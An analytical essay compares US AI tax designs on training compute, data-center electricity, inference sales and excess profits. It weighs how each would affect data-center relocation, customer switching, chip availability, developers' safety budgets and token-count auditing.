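What is taxed and who owes the tax can matter as much as the rate. A tax can make AI more dangerous by moving data centers abroad, sending customers to less careful developers, freeing chips for those developers, or shrinking safety budgets. This comparison assumes the United States acts alone and the tax adds about 3% to the cost of whatever it covers.

### A tax on training compute

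Mowshowitz objects that a tax on use misses the work that produces dangerous models. A tax on training compute would cover that work. The government could charge for each hour of chip time a developer uses to build a model, or for each floating-point operation (FLOP), the basic calculation a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues consider a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives to a token tax, and Casar's earlier plan counted training compute alongside tokens. None of the 2026 bills taxes training alone.

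A tax on training spending would give customers little reason to leave a developer that paid it. The developer pays for training once, however many tokens it sells afterwards, so the tax doesn't raise the cost of supplying one more token. The price that earned the most profit before the tax still does, so the developer has to pay the tax itself. A 3% tax would add $30 million to the cost of a $1 billion training run, enough to employ 60 safety researchers for a year at $500,000 each.

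Training is also the easiest AI work to move, though Wilson's evidence on research covers only moves between American states. If a developer trained abroad, it would have to protect the weights there. If it trained less, its cloud provider could rent the spare chips to a rival.

Tax officials would also have to separate training from inference. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and adjusting it based on the results. Attempting the problems is inference, so a developer could report much of this work as untaxed inference. Gordon and Patel add that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. Developers at the frontier would probably pay more than those behind them, since matching an existing model usually takes less compute than developing the original.

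### A tax on data centers in the country

Salinas's electricity tax would equal about 2.9% of the annual cost of a data center's AI chips. A 100-megawatt data center would owe about $8.8 million a year. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it holds about 50,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they cost $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year if the operator replaces them every five years. The tax would be a smaller percentage of the full cost of running the site.

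The tax covers every model that runs on American machines. A customer who switched from Claude to Kimi on an American host would still bear the tax, but could avoid it by buying Kimi from a host in Malaysia. So the tax gives customers more reason to change where a model runs than which model they use.

The evidence on relocation is better for this tax than for any other, though still indirect. Leakage stayed well below 100% even after China banned Bitcoin mining, and Washington State's lapsed tax break suggests that existing AI data centers would stay but some new ones would be built elsewhere. The chips for those new data centers would also go elsewhere, and Chinese developers could rent time on some of them.

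Developers that rent their computing might not bear much of this tax while computing is scarce. In a shortage, a chip's rent depends on what the most eager customers will pay, so a data center's owner can't easily add the tax to the rent. That protects the renters' safety budgets. A developer that owns its data centers would bear the tax itself.

### Taxes on inference sold to domestic users

A tax on all inference sold to Americans gives sellers no reason to move their servers, because they owe the same amount wherever the servers are. Digital services taxes and European VAT already work this way. If Anthropic and Moonshot both owe 3%, Fable 5.2 still costs four times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the tax gives customers no reason to switch. The tax only works this way if the government can collect from foreign sellers, which is harder when the buyer is a consumer.

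Customers would buy somewhat fewer tokens, and sellers could use the spare chips for training or for customers abroad. American developers probably depend more on US sales than Chinese developers do, so the tax would take a larger share of their revenue and leave them less money for safety work.

A theoretical model suggests that a 3% tax on tokens would reduce developers' spending on safety only slightly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a developer that sells access to its AI to competing companies, which bear the cost of its errors, such as bad legal advice. In this model, higher running costs never increase safety spending and usually reduce it. Suppose the most anyone would pay for those companies' product is $100, and each unit costs $40 to make, including $10 of tokens. A 3% tax on the tokens adds 30 cents, so the companies make 0.5% less, and safety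 investment falls by less than 0.5%. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which developers have the least commercial reason to prevent.

A tax on consumers alone would shift even less business toward other developers, because companies would have no token tax to avoid by switching models, moving their accounts abroad or hosting models themselves. European VAT shows that a government can run such a tax at a much higher rate, though nobody seems to have measured whether it changes which chatbot people choose.

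The consumer tax would raise less money, and it wouldn't serve Casar's purpose, because an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would owe nothing. The tax also wouldn't apply to free chatbots. Sellers would have to distinguish consumers from businesses, and the United States has no equivalent of the VAT number that European sellers can ask for.

### A tax on profits above a normal return

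Kelly's bill includes a tax on excess profits, and Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high returns that come from scarcity or market power. Neither tax would change the price of a token or the cost of a chip. The Tax Foundation's preferred policy, letting companies deduct an investment immediately and then taxing their profits, has nearly the same effect. At a 21% rate, the government in effect pays 21% of the investment through the deduction and later takes 21% of the earnings, so an investment that was worth making before the tax is still worth making. Warner's bill would move away from this design by ending immediate deductions for AI data centers.

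Whether a profit tax deters investment depends on how the government treats losses. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of earning $60 billion and an 80% chance of earning nothing. On average it earns $12 billion, so it is worth starting. A 50% tax on the winner's $50 billion profit would leave $35 billion, and a 20% chance of that is worth $7 billion, so investors would no longer pay $10 billion for it. If the government also refunded half of any loss, the project would be worth $11 billion on average and would go ahead. Without refunds, the project is worth starting only if the tax rate is 20% or lower.

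A company could still avoid the tax by moving its profits abroad without moving any servers or staff. For now the tax would collect little from developers that are losing money, and it wouldn't cut their safety budgets. Profitable competitors such as Google would pay. Gordon and Patel warn that meaningful revenue may be years away.

### How a government would count tokens

Cuban's fixed charge per token and the part of Casar's tax based on the value of tokens both require a reliable token count. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies do the counting, because these companies run models for many developers and already record how much computing each one uses. The cloud company would check the developer's figures, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

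The cloud company would first compare the developer's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. If it couldn't verify the count that way, it would charge a standard amount based on how many tokens an average request uses, with separate rates for different models and languages. (Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion.) If that also failed, auditors would examine how the model had generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues treat this full audit as a last resort because developers want to protect their trade secrets. But they also call the log checks and standard rates unsolved problems, so for now the government would have to rely on full audits.

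Counting tokens is difficult partly because many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most major sellers bill for this reasoning but show customers only a summary. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model reliably caught a dishonest seller after about 70 queries. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent auditing methods could miss large errors, and it recommends relying on evidence that the seller doesn't control.

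Those studies concern sellers who overstate token counts to overcharge their customers. A tax gives sellers an incentive to understate the count to the government. Doing both would be risky because the tax office could compare a seller's report with its customers' bills.

A tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill, as Irwin and colleagues propose, avoids most of the token counting. At 10%, a developer that bills $1 million owes $100,000 whether the bill covers one billion tokens or two. Auditors would mainly need invoices, which business customers also keep. Auditors would still need token counts to tax free services or a company's own use.

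The plan is weaker when the cloud company is also the developer, as Google is for Gemini, because the company would be checking its own figures. Irwin and colleagues would still hold such a company to the same rules.

### Self-hosting and in-house AI

A company that runs Kimi on its own machines has no seller to bill it and no cloud company to keep records. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their plan. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips, and on chips that can produce proof of the computations they have run. Either would take years to set up and require the government to monitor many companies that don't sell AI.

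A 3% tax would seldom make self-hosting worthwhile. Suppose a specialist host keeps its chips busy 80% of the time, while a company's own chips are busy 40% of the time because its staff go home at night. Each token then costs the company twice as much in chips. A heavy charge on every token, including stored input, could still make self-hosting cheaper. The consumer-only tax that Irwin and colleagues favor would remove most of the incentive to self-host, because companies would owe nothing on the tokens they bought.

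Large companies could also avoid some taxes by building their own AI. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on access through an API, which software uses to send requests to a model, would encourage companies to develop AI in-house. A startup that builds a legal assistant on Claude would pay the tax on every request, while a large technology company using its own model for the same work would pay nothing.

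Taxing purchased computing has a similar flaw. If two developers each use $10 billion worth of computing a year, and one rents all of it while the other owns its data centers, a 3% tax would cost the first $300 million and the second nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on rented computing, while Google, Meta and xAI have built large data centers. The tax would therefore favor three companies that score lower than Anthropic and OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, even if no development moved abroad.

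Faivre and Cen suggest combining a tax on AI services with a tax on data centers' electricity. The electricity tax covers both owned and rented machines, but it gives companies a reason to compute abroad. Wyden's staff would estimate the largest operators' receipts from their costs. According to Osmonbekov, Casar's bill covers some transactions between affiliated companies. That would help if a developer sold tokens cheaply to its own subsidiary.

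### Exempting small companies and open-weight models

Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold so that the tax doesn't overburden small ones. A poorly designed threshold makes the tax bill jump. If companies owe 3% of all their revenue once it reaches $200 million, a developer that grows from $199 million to $201 million goes from owing nothing to owing about $6 million. It might hold back sales or split in two to stay below the threshold. If the government taxed only revenue above $200 million, the same developer would owe $30,000, and every company above the threshold would pay $6 million less than it would without the exemption.

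The choice of threshold also affects safety. If a tax had the same revenue threshold as New York's safety law, small developers would be exempt from both, so they would gain customers without having to publish a safety framework. At a 3% tax rate, the gain would be small. A government could avoid even this risk by basing safety duties on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's revenue.

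The case for exempting open-weight models is that they give large developers more competition and that taxing every user is impractical. But a government can tax the companies that sell access to these models. An American host of Kimi bills its customers just as Anthropic does, and a 3% tax on both would give neither a tax advantage. Under that design, only self-hosted use would go untaxed. Cuban's exemption would also cover commercial hosts, so customers could avoid the tax without running the models themselves.

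Such an exemption would shift some use to models with weaker protections, though Arena's tests suggest that the gap varies by model. A 3% price difference would move very few customers, but Cuban's 50-cent charge would move more, mainly away from cheap closed models such as Luna.

An exemption also gives companies a reason to redesign products to qualify. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies could do this under the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source AI and scientific research. A company might publish a model that few others can afford to run, or one without its usual safety filters. The paper has few examples from AI because the law was new, so it cites older cases such as Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

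The AI Act denies its open-source exemption to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A tax could likewise exempt only open-weight models below a set level of capability. A developer of a more dangerous model would then have no tax incentive to publish its weights.

### A levy on foreign AI services

Europe now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods, and a government could do something similar for AI. None of the American proposals includes a general levy of this kind. Wyden's staff come closest, suggesting a withholding tax on payments for data centers in orbit.

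A tax on inference sold to domestic users already covers imports, so an import levy matters mainly for taxes on training or data centers. Suppose American data centers owe 2% of their receipts, and an American bank pays a developer in Beijing $1 million for tokens. If computing accounts for half the price, the bank would withhold a levy of 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. A levy to match a training tax would be harder to calculate, because the tax office would need to know how much compute went into the foreign model and how many tokens the developer expected to sell.

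The main difficulty is recognizing AI inside other services. A Canadian accounting firm might use Kimi to prepare an American customer's tax return and send only the finished return. Yew and colleagues describe a version of this problem under the AI Act. If a person outside Europe reads a model's output and makes a decision that affects Europeans, the company can argue that nobody used the AI in Europe. A levy that covered all such work would become a tax on imported services in general, which would probably provoke retaliation.

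### Rewards for safety work

A tax could favor careful developers by charging them less. Faivre and Cen suggest exemptions or lower rates for models that do well on safety benchmarks. Based on the earlier price estimates, if a developer that passed paid nothing and one that failed paid 3%, the careful developer would gain roughly 2% to 6% in sales. A foreign developer that owed the tax on its American sales could also qualify for the lower rate, so Moonshot would have the same reason to improve as Anthropic.

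The weakness is that developers would train their models to pass a safety test. Testers would need questions that developers hadn't seen, and would have to keep replacing them.

A government could instead refund part of what companies spend on safety. In Tsoy's model, subsidies for safety training can increase it, depending on who gets them. If customer companies already do their own safety training, subsidizing the developer replaces some of that work and leaves the total unchanged, while subsidizing the customers raises the total. If doubling the training data halves the number of accidents, a 20% subsidy raises the total by about 12%. Customers don't have the same incentive to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon, so credits for that work would have to go to the developer.

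A government could also exempt safety research from a compute tax. No bill proposes this, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer could therefore label much of its ordinary training as safety work, and auditors would struggle to dispute the label.

Spending the revenue on independent testing may be simpler. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing center, in fiscal year 2026. A 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would have raised about fifty times as much. Congress would have to reserve the money for testing, or it could be spent on anything. Better testing could also make other rules work, including a tax discount for safe models.

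### Several countries acting together

Irwin and colleagues propose that a "coalition of the willing" adopt token taxes together, mainly so that the United States and China can't pressure each country separately. Faivre and Cen add that joint adoption would leave fewer places for companies to move their computing.

A data center tax would benefit more from joint adoption than the other designs, but a US tax alone would already reach much of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, countries other than the United States and China together had only about a tenth of AI computing power. Adding Europe, Canada and Japan would therefore matter mostly for future data centers.

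Each country that joins a joint tax makes staying out more rewarding, because a holdout like the United Arab Emirates would have fewer untaxed rivals for investment. A large member can also bargain for special treatment, as the United States did when it won an exemption for its multinationals from parts of the global minimum tax. If China stayed out, DeepSeek and Moonshot could still train at home untaxed.

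A government could start with a low rate and raise it only as other countries adopted their own taxes. Nobody in Congress has proposed this for AI. Countries would have to agree on which taxes counted as equivalent, and one that taxed electricity might not accept another's tax on chatbot subscriptions.

### The five designs side by side

The table shows the likely effects of each tax if the United States adopts it alone at a rate of about 3%, without exemptions.

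| Tax | Do data centers move abroad? | Do customers switch developers? | Do chips become available to others? | Do safety budgets shrink? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Some training does | Hardly, at first | Yes | Yes, since developers bear most of the tax | Train abroad, or report training as inference |
| Data centers in the country | Some new ones do | A little, to hosts abroad | Yes, mostly to sites abroad | A little, less for those that rent in a shortage | Build the next site abroad |
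| All inference sold to domestic users | No | Hardly, if foreign sellers pay too | A few | A little | Develop or host a model in-house |
| Inference sold to consumers only | No | Hardly, if foreign sellers pay too | Very few | Very little | Claim to be a business |
| Profits above a normal return | Hardly, if losses earn refunds | No | Hardly, if losses earn refunds | Hardly at all for developers making losses | Report profits in a low-tax country |
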